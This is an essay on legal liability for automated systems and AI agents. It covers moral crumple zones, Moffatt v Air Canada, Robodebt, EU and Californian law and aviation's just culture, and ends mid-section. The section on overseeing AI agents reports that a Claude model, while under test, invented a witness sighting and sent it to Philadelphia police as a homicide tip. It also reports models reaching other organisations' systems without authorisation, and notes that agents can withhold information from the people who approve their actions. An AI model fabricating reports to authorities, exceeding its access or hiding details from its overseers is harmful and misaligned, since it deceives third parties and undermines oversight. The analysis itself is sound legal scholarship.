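A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this preserves the reputation of the system and its makers.

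One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

The Tempe case resembles this in some ways. Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking system, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the one who remained, but only Vasquez was convicted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil jury divided the blame as the Miami jury did.

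But Vasquez had agreed to watch the road and was being paid to do it. She could have looked up and seen the road, and she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, while the operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret a misleading light. Research on attention does not fully excuse her, because Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while they were trying to see them, whereas Vasquez had put her phone in the console at the start of the trip.

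This reply is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, but it doesn't excuse Uber. An employer that assigns a task people are known to perform badly, and then removes the safeguards, makes failure more likely whoever does the job. Uber also had more time than she did to consider the danger. Elish's argument is therefore most persuasive as an objection to blaming the operator alone. It would have been fairer to prosecute both or, if the evidence against Uber fell short of a crime, to hold a public civil trial in which a jury could weigh Uber's decisions against hers.

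The argument would be much stronger for an operator who had put her phone away and kept her eyes on the road, but whose mind had wandered after hours of uneventful driving. If she reacted two seconds late and killed someone, a prosecutor could still say that an attentive person would have braked in time. But few people could do her job well, and most of the fault would lie with the company that designed it.

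## Organisations that act on automated output

When software replies to a customer or bills a citizen and no employee checks the result first, the organisation has to answer for any mistake, because there is no individual user, such as a driver or radiologist, to blame. This is fairly simple if liability requires only carelessness. It is harder if liability depends on what the organisation knew, because an organisation knows things only through its staff. A Canadian claim over two air tickets required only carelessness, while an Australian scandal over welfare debts came to depend on what officials knew.

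### A chatbot's advice on fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out discounts after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

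Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things, and succeeded on all of them:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was selling Moffatt a service.
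- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- **Carelessness.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another.
- **Resulting loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Vicarious liability would probably have defeated the argument even if Moffatt had spoken to a person.

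The finding of carelessness rests on little evidence. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had tested it, so Rivers inferred carelessness from the contradiction and the airline's failure to explain it. A company with good testing records might have a stronger defence. But if a wrong answer is always enough to establish carelessness, the rule is close to strict liability.

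Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Lawyers have to verify AI output because courts and clients rely on what they file. In this case the customer relied on the airline's information, so the airline had the duty to check it.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost, but two $10 errors made them $20 too low. By the decision's own figures, the tickets cost C$1,640.36 and should have cost C$969.48, a difference of C$670.88.

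Hedley (2024) cautioned that *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024) called it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both seem right. The case was easy because the outcome did not depend on what anyone at Air Canada knew.

### How averaging produced false debts

The Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover welfare overpayments, from July 2015 to November 2019. It was not technically AI, as a lawyer points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The software only had to divide one number by another and compare the result with a third.

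Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and then studies for 13 fortnights without pay. While studying she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which (to simplify the real rules) falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging instead gives her an income of

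$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

which would cut her benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450. Over 13 fortnights the software finds an overpayment of

13 × $450 = $5,850

although she owes nothing. The errors do not cancel out, because in the fortnights when averaging understates her pay she was not claiming the benefit.

Students were especially exposed to mistaken debts from income averaging because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as Austaxpolicy explains. Professor Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and later analysed the data for the public inquiry. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

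Before Robodebt, officers looked into mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. The new system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figures. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software assumed the average was correct and issued a debt notice, without any official having to see a payslip. The government could then take the money from the person's tax refund or bank account. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) notes that the government already had a legal power to demand payslips, and that many people struggled to find records several years old.

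The scheme therefore relied on welfare recipients to catch its mistakes, much as Air Canada expected its customers to do. The lawyer whom IDM quotes thought the inquiry's basic message was that "There should have been a human in the loop". An officer would have stopped many false debts by asking for payslips, but merely approving the averages would have repeated the same unlawful calculation.

The government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

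### The first settlement

By the time Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021, the government had admitted that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and had refunded most of the money. The claimants had a strong case in unjust enrichment, which makes a defendant give back money it had no right to receive. Their negligence claim was weak because the government probably owed them no duty of care. Welfare law let people appeal decisions to a tribunal, and earlier courts had held that this right of appeal ruled out a negligence claim.

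So an airline owed a duty of care over a discounted fare, while a government probably owed none to hundreds of thousands of people it had wrongly billed. Appeals can reasonably replace negligence claims when an official makes an isolated mistake, but they work badly when the same mistake is repeated in every case and the government ignores the appeal rulings. By May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, which the government neither followed nor challenged in court.

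The settlement of $112 million was mainly compensation for the time people had gone without their money. At 5.5 per cent a year, simple interest on about $721 million for three years would be

0.055 × $721 million × 3 ≈ $119 million

The claimants had also sought exemplary (punitive) damages, alleging that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy thought they should have known that averaging was unreliable, but seriously doubted that the claimants could prove actual knowledge. The strongest documents in the claimants' opening submissions did not establish it, and neither side planned to call the ministers or officials as witnesses. The judge also had to consider how serious the accusation was and how unlikely such conduct would be, and he recalled the saying that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

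### Misfeasance and the second settlement

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's main findings about what officials knew. In late 2014, while the Department of Human Services was designing the scheme, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's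 "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

Many of these documents had not been available to the claimants in 2021. They now made it possible to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong with four elements:

1. A public officer, purporting to carry out official duties, does something beyond the officer's legal power.
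2. The officer knows that it is unlawful or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is.
3. The officer intends harm, knows that harm is likely, or is consciously indifferent to the risk of it.
4. The act causes damage.

An official who should have spotted the problem but never thought about it does not commit misfeasance. Nor does an official who suspects that a scheme is unlawful but honestly believes that it harms nobody. The same person must at least suspect both that the scheme is unlawful and that it harms someone.

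The government agreed to settle again in 2025, for up to $548.5 million on top of the $112 million from 2021. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) invited people to register for compensation, and Beach approved the terms in June 2026. Up to $475 million is for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs.

Most people who paid money towards an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving a loss. People who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a false debt contributed to someone's death, people close to them can also claim for their own psychiatric illness. People whose debts were based on their own payslips receive no compensation.

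Because of the settlement, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance. Beach said the tort is "not easily made out", though he thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017. If the claimants had proved it against an official, he expected "smooth sailing" in making the government liable, either vicariously or because the official's acts counted as the government's own. It was harder to find an official with the necessary state of mind.

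### What different officials knew

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people the inquiry had referred, shows how hard that would have been. Social Services had legal advice against averaging, but Serena Wilson, one of its deputy secretaries, accepted assurances from Human Services in 2015 that the scheme would not use it. The compliance branch at Human Services knew the scheme would use averaging, but had a "profound ignorance" of social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. In January 2017 those lawyers drafted a note on averaging, then waited for their "client", the officials who ran the scheme, to decide whether to seek outside advice. Deputy secretary Malisa Golightly had been unsure whether to "scare the horses" by seeking it, and decided not to.

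Refusing advice can look like wilful blindness, but not asking a lawyer is usually an omission, which is not enough under *Global-Tech*.

The facts were scattered partly through deliberate deception. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew averaging would be central to the scheme and intentionally misled Social Services officials about it in 2015. It also found that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities, but found too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. It cleared the other four and remarked that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

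One of those four was Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister. In February 2015 he signed a document that said the scheme would need new legislation, and about five weeks later a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that said it would not. The Royal Commission, as Beach quotes it, found that he should have asked why the advice had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, because the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio that year and ministers have to rely on their departments. His workload is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one against a charge of carelessness, because he had been told about the legal problem so recently.

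### When an organisation counts as knowing

Courts have several ways to decide whose knowledge counts as an organisation's. In criminal cases, English courts traditionally looked to its "directing mind", usually the board or top managers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder but had only full-price packets on the shelf, and its manager had not noticed. The House of Lords held that the manager's failure was not Tesco's, so the company could rely on its system of supervision as a defence. The test favours large organisations because their directors rarely know what happens in a shop.

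In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, asked whose knowledge the particular law meant to treat as the company's. Two investment managers had secretly used their company's authority to buy a large stake in a listed business. The company had to disclose the stake as soon as it knew about the purchase. The court held that the company knew because the manager who made the purchase knew, since otherwise a board could avoid the law by paying less attention. Since December 2023, a British company can also be guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of the manager's authority.

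These rules all require one person who knew enough, but some American courts have gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. A federal appeals court held that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee understood both the withdrawals and the reporting rule. Under that approach, the Australian government knew from 2015 that it was about to use a method of doubtful legality.

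Other courts refuse to combine what different people knew when the law requires dishonesty. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but his agent did not and praised it to a buyer. The owner was not liable for fraud because neither man had been dishonest. In 2010 a different American appeals court rejected "collective knowledge" as proof that a company had knowingly made false claims under the False Claims Act.

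### Whether to add up what staff knew

The best argument for adding together what an organisation's employees know is that the organisation controls how they share information. A sole trader who read the 2014 legal advice and then used averaging anyway would be reckless. Dividing the work between two departments does not make it any safer for the people who receive the bills, and judging each individual's knowledge separately rewards managers who keep the lawyers away from the programmers. Automation strengthens the argument because it removes the officer who handled a whole file and might have noticed that the average did not match the payslips.

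But nobody is reckless in the subjective sense if nobody knows enough to see the risk. If the law added together all the information a large organisation holds, the organisation would "know" almost everything. A bank with 50,000 employees could then be reckless about any danger that one of them had once mentioned in an email. When the organisation is a government, taxpayers pay the damages.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a court can combine the conduct of several employees to find that a company was negligent, but not to find that it was reckless. For recklessness, the court must decide whether the company authorised or permitted the offence, which the prosecution can prove by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. This division seems right, because an organisation that fails to put together what its staff know is careless, perhaps grossly so, and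 a court can find that without attributing a state of mind to the organisation.

Robodebt's victims had to prove something worse than carelessness because they had little recourse in negligence law. Parliament could give people that recourse by creating a duty of care for automated decisions, much as EU law places duties on deployers of some AI systems.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a different remedy, making sure that particular people receive the information. It said departments should attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the proposals they send to Cabinet ministers. Senior officials should be told about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal problems. A department that leaves legal advice in draft should finish it within three months or record why it will not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government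 had implemented the recommendation on Cabinet proposals by February 2026. A minister who approves a proposal with a legal warning attached will find it much harder to deny knowing about the risk.

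## What care the overseer of an AI agent owes

On the night of 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, which had built the model and was testing it, disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip after Anthropic told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on the police department's site for unsolved murders, had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe anyone. Claude's instructions were never to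 log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip stayed in the site's records, marked as spam, and never went to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

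### Fault at each stage

No court has ruled on the incident, so any account of who was at fault is analysis rather than law. A negligence claim also requires harm, and this tip seems to have caused almost none. Suppose instead that detectives had read the tip and questioned an innocent resident of the street, who lost his job as a result.

Anthropic's most important decision was probably to let the model use live websites. Some web pages have forms that go to the police, a hospital or a charity, and a false entry can do harm. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions in software or tested the model on copies of the pages. Both precautions look easy, so leaving them out was probably negligent unless the test needed real submissions. The ban on submitting "anything destructive" suggests somebody had thought about harmful submissions, but it left the model to decide which ones were harmful.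 According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures it disclosed.

The chance of harm on any one page was small, but a single decision covered every page the model would visit. Suppose that one visit in 20,000 ends in a harmful submission, and a company plans 100,000 visits. It should expect about five harmful submissions, and the chance of at least one is

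1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

A manager who knew these figures and, for no good reason, went ahead without a block would be reckless. One who never thought about forms would be negligent, and might also be reckless under *Safeco*'s objective test if the risk was obvious enough.

Having a person watch every visit live would probably have cost more than it was worth. But software could have held any form addressed to a government site until someone approved it, and a company that omits such a simple check may well be negligent. Recklessness would require more, such as a manager knowing that nothing was checking the model's submissions and letting the test continue.

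On 30 July, twelve days after the tip, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The Philadelphia test was different because it was meant to use real web pages. Still, after 30 July few people running tests at the company could say they had never considered harm to outsiders. The disclosure came too late to make anyone reckless about the tip, but it does affect how carefully the company should have run later tests and searched its old logs.

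Anthropic's search for more break-ins gives some idea of how much checking was possible after the event. It covered about 481 million transcripts, or records of what the models did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would have needed about 77 years, working full time. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew of. It found the false tip 19 days later. The search may not have included the Philadelphia test, or may have passed over the tip because it was not a break-in.

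A company with complete logs should be able to list every form its agents have submitted to outside websites. If Anthropic could easily have made such a list in July, taking 72 days to find the tip looks negligent. Merely putting off the search would not be wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, but deleting the logs to avoid finding out would be, if the person responsible believed the logs very probably contained a submission like this one.

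A company deciding whether to report an incident usually knows what happened. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because a person who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it once he notices it. American tort law recognises a similar duty when someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm. A false murder tip could create such a risk if it led to an armed arrest.

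Nine days may be a reasonable time to investigate a batch of incidents, but a phone call on the first day could have warned the police to ignore the tip. A delay like that is negligent if nobody had a good reason for it, and reckless if someone realises detectives might be acting on the tip and still says nothing. Regulation may settle part of this. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the White House is requiring AI companies to report security incidents, though a false tip may not count as one.

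### Who should owe the care

In Philadelphia one company built the model, put it to use and was responsible for watching it. More often a developer sells the model, a deployer puts it to use, a user gives it a task, and an employee has to approve what it does. Legal scholars disagree about which of them should be liable and for what.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends ordinary negligence as the main rule for developers. The same model can write software, answer customers and do research, so a flexible standard suits it better than rules written for one kind of product. Negligence also takes account of public benefits that the developer is not paid for. A developer that had to pay for every harm but earned only part of the benefit might hold back a useful model.

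Ramakrishnan nevertheless proposes two changes to negligence law. First, developers would owe a duty of care covering economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, courts would adopt a "malfunction doctrine", which would let an injured person take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect.

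Both changes would help people harmed by a false tip. Negligence law often gives no compensation for economic loss, such as the innocent man's lost wages, or for emotional harm, such as the distress that false hope might cause the victim's family. An outsider would also struggle to find out who designed the test and what they had considered. The malfunction doctrine, like the tribunal's reasoning in *Moffatt*, could move towards strict liability unless a developer with good testing records had a real chance of persuading the jury.

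Ramakrishnan accepts that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and therefore also wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance. The police tip supports that concern. The police had it in their records but did not know what it was until Anthropic searched its logs and told them, and a company more worried about lawsuits might have searched less.

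Another approach borrows from agency law, which governs cases where one person (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for them. A human agent must interpret instructions sensibly and sometimes ask what the principal wants. A temporary worker told not to submit anything destructive would probably have realised that this ruled out inventing evidence about a murder.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds this body of law useful for identifying problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work on AI. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website without saying which products to sell or which methods are acceptable, so the agent has to use its discretion. A principal could offer a human agent a share of the profit or threaten dismissal, but neither would necessarily influence an AI agent. The AI agent may also work too fast for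 anyone to follow, and pass tasks to other agents that the overseer knows even less about. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find it circular to ask people to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance".

Agency law could reward poor oversight if applied carelessly. A principal is usually less responsible for an agent who works independently, so operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate", as Matthew Oliver warns in a passage Kolt quotes. Kolt prefers another agency-law rule, under which a principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI could apply to developers, deployers and anyone else who supervises an agent. Kolt would divide liability among them by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

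This rule normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Many people could have predicted that an agent allowed to roam random websites would eventually send somebody false information, even if few would have predicted a false murder tip. The broader description seems fairer, because the same precaution would have prevented the murder tip and other false messages.

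Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) deals with laws that depend on what someone knew or intended. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime when he knows he has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, and it is doubtful that a model can "know" anything in the legal sense. So the conduct looks like a crime, but nobody had the state of mind it requires.

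Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards, or have the law attribute an intention where none exists. They argue that nobody should owe less care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This is persuasive for compensation, since an employer already answers for its employees' wrongs and should not escape liability by automating their jobs. Attributing intention is more dangerous in criminal law, because a court could treat a careless tester as someone who knowingly lied to the police. The judge in *Fivehouse* made the same mistake when he treated an unchecked brief as an intentional falsehood.

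*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes rules that depend on control, authorisation and reliance, which can each involve a different person. When a firm buys an agent, the developer largely controls how it behaves, a manager authorises its access to the firm's accounts, and an employee relies on its report that a task is finished. Considering all three factors makes it harder to blame the employee just because she was the last person involved. But the rules would still need a way to rank the three factors when they conflict.

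Htin focuses on deployers and would make them responsible for ensuring that oversight can work. The deployer decides how many actions the overseer must review, what she sees on her screen and whether she can stop the agent. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that would be an impossible burden for her may be a small one for her employer. She cannot halve her own workload, for example, but her employer can hire a second reviewer. This approach does less for people harmed by an agent that nobody was supposed to oversee.

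Strict liability would make the injured person's case simplest, because he would not have to show that anyone made a mistake. It also gives companies a reason to run fewer risky agents, whereas liability in negligence depends mainly on whether they ran each one carefully. Renee Henson, whom Ramakrishnan cites, defends strict liability for catastrophic harms, and Krook would apply it to users when the risks are common knowledge. It suits a company that can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, but it would be harsh on an employee with an ordinary salary, who could lose her savings over a mistake no reasonable person would have caught.

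| Approach | Whom it mainly binds | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted negligence (Ramakrishnan) | Developers | Lack of reasonable care, or a serious malfunction |
| Negligent selection or supervision (Kolt) | Developers, deployers and others who supervise agents | A careless choice of agent, or careless control of it |
| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | The people and companies that design, deploy or use AI | Conduct below the standard, whatever anyone intended |
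| Control, authorisation and reliance (*Acting with AI*) | Whoever had the relevant role, perhaps including the individual overseer | That person's part in the harmful action |
| Workable oversight (Htin) | Deployers | That the deployer made proper oversight impractical |
| Strict liability | Developers or users, depending on the proposal | That the AI caused the harm |

The fairest way to combine these approaches may be for companies to compensate the victim, with little or no proof of fault required, and for an individual overseer to face personal consequences only for her own carelessness or worse.

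### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed oversight rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence. An agent that fills in forms on websites would not usually count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. If the system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone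 acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it appears to endanger people, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which would have been long enough to find the Philadelphia tip.

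Neither article makes an individual overseer liable or gives an injured person a right to compensation. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A national court might also treat a breach as evidence of negligence. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

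Critics object that these articles set up the overseer to take the blame, as operators do in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A company can choose an employee, train her, give her a stop button and later say that she should have pressed it. Article 14 deals with automation bias mainly by helping her stay aware of it, but doctors warned about unreliable AI still followed its wrong advice.

The Act's wording is better than this criticism suggests, because it places the duties on companies. An employer that gives an overseer more work than she can review has arguably failed to give her the necessary support, so the employer may itself be in breach of Article 26. The criticism is more convincing about what happens after an accident. The logs will show when she clicked "approve", but there may be no record of the meeting at which a manager doubled her workload. Deployers should therefore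 have to record how many decisions each overseer handles and how much time she has for them.

### Two directives and a California statute

The EU also considered making it easier for injured people to sue. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. A deployer that ignored the provider's instructions on monitoring, for example, could have faced that presumption. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

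The EU's new Product Liability Directive has become law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It makes developers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard for the claimant to prove. It does not impose liability on the overseer or on a business that only uses the software.

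Under the directive, an overseer's carelessness does not reduce what a developer owes the victim. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed the victims in *Benavides* only its own third of the compensation. The directive's main limitation is that only individuals can claim, and only for losses from death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or the destruction of data. The man who lost his job over a false tip could not claim his wages unless he had also suffered one of those harms.

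Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that they are not liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording seems broad enough to include an individual employee. The statute would also rule out the argument that the tribunal in *Moffatt* thought Air Canada was making about its chatbot.

AB 316 does not remove other defences. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people were partly at fault. An overseer can also argue that she took reasonable care, and the statute does not define how much care is reasonable.

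### What a court could weigh

A court would have to work out the standard of care from the circumstances. Seven factors seem especially relevant to someone who supervises an agent:

| Factor | When it calls for more care |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action, or undoing it would be slow and expensive |
| Stakes | A mistake could injure someone, cost a lot of money or damage a reputation |
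| Access granted | The agent can reach money, private data or people outside the organisation |
| Known error rate | The agent often makes this kind of mistake, or nobody has measured how often it does |
| Time and authority to intervene | The overseer can stop the agent and has long enough to decide |
| Logs | The records are good enough for someone to find and correct past mistakes |
| Response to warnings | Somebody has already reported a similar problem |

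An overseer's time and authority affect both how much care is owed and who owes it. If an overseer lacks either, the duty should fall mainly on the person who could have provided it. Good logs can justify less checking in advance when someone can correct mistakes later, but they also make it harder to excuse a failure to look for those mistakes. Kolt points out that designers can make AI agents keep detailed records of their activities automatically, so a deployer has little excuse for having none.

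### An approver with 400 requests a day

Imagine a company that stores drawings for architects and uses an AI agent to organise them. One employee must approve everything the agent wants to do, and it sends her 400 requests a day. If she works for seven hours, she has

7 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 63 seconds

for each request. That is long enough to read a short message, but not to compare two folders of drawings.

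She should not spend the same time on every request. Suppose that 12 of them are permanent deletions, 48 are messages to customers and 340 are changes that anyone can undo, such as renaming a file. She could spend 12 minutes on each deletion and 3 minutes on each message, and check a random tenth of the other changes for 3 minutes each:

12 × 12 + 48 × 3 + 34 × 3 = 390 minutes

This leaves her half an hour to spare, but she has to approve 306 requests unread. That is reasonable if the changes really are reversible and her employer has agreed to it. Her sample will probably miss a rare mistake, so the agent should not have permission to do anything more serious under the label of a routine change.

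The Hand formula supports this division. If one deletion in 200 is wrong and the average loss is £20,000, the expected loss is £100 per deletion. Twelve minutes of her time might cost £5, so the check is worth making even if it catches only half the mistakes. If one routine change in 50 is wrong and costs £5 to put right, the expected loss is 10p per change. That would not justify spending three minutes on every change, though the sample is still useful for detecting whether the agent has started making more mistakes.

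Now suppose she approves the deletion of an architect's only set of drawings after looking at the request for four seconds. She had time to check the request, knew the deletion was irreversible and had the authority to refuse. She was negligent, and her employer would normally be vicariously liable to the architect. If a colleague had warned her that morning that the agent was confusing customers' folders, and she remembered the warning when she approved the deletion, she was probably reckless as well.

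Her position is much better if all 400 requests are permanent deletions and her manager expects her to clear them by the end of the day. She cannot check them properly in 63 seconds each. If she has told her manager this, she has done much of what a reasonable employee could do, although she should still refuse any deletion that looks wrong. A manager who hears this and changes nothing knowingly takes a risk with customers' drawings. The company may then be liable for the way it organised the work, even if a court decides that she was not careless.

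Whether she was negligent also depends on what she could see. If the agent describes the deletion as "removing duplicate files" and shows her nothing else, she cannot check that description from what it shows her. Kolt notes that AI agents can withhold information and that their recorded reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. To verify the request, she needs an independent source, such as a list from the storage system of the files the agent would delete. If her employer could have provided that list and did not, most of the fault is the employer's, and the developer may share the fault if the product made such a list impossible. But she was negligent if she could have opened the list with one click and never did.

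## Aviation's graded treatment of error

An employee who approves a wrong deletion may be the only person who knows why she did it, and she has little reason to explain if she could lose her job for it. Civil aviation has worked on the same problem for fifty years. Regulators want pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to admit mistakes that nobody else may have noticed, so they have agreed not to punish many of those mistakes. This is an example of graded culpability, in which the legal response is more severe the more the person is at fault.

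### Just culture

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* defines aviation's principle of "just culture" as one under which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". They can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

Just culture replaced the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason objected that "no blame" did not address people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, took dangerous risks. But aviation organisations that had tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

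Reason's method for drawing it is a series of questions:
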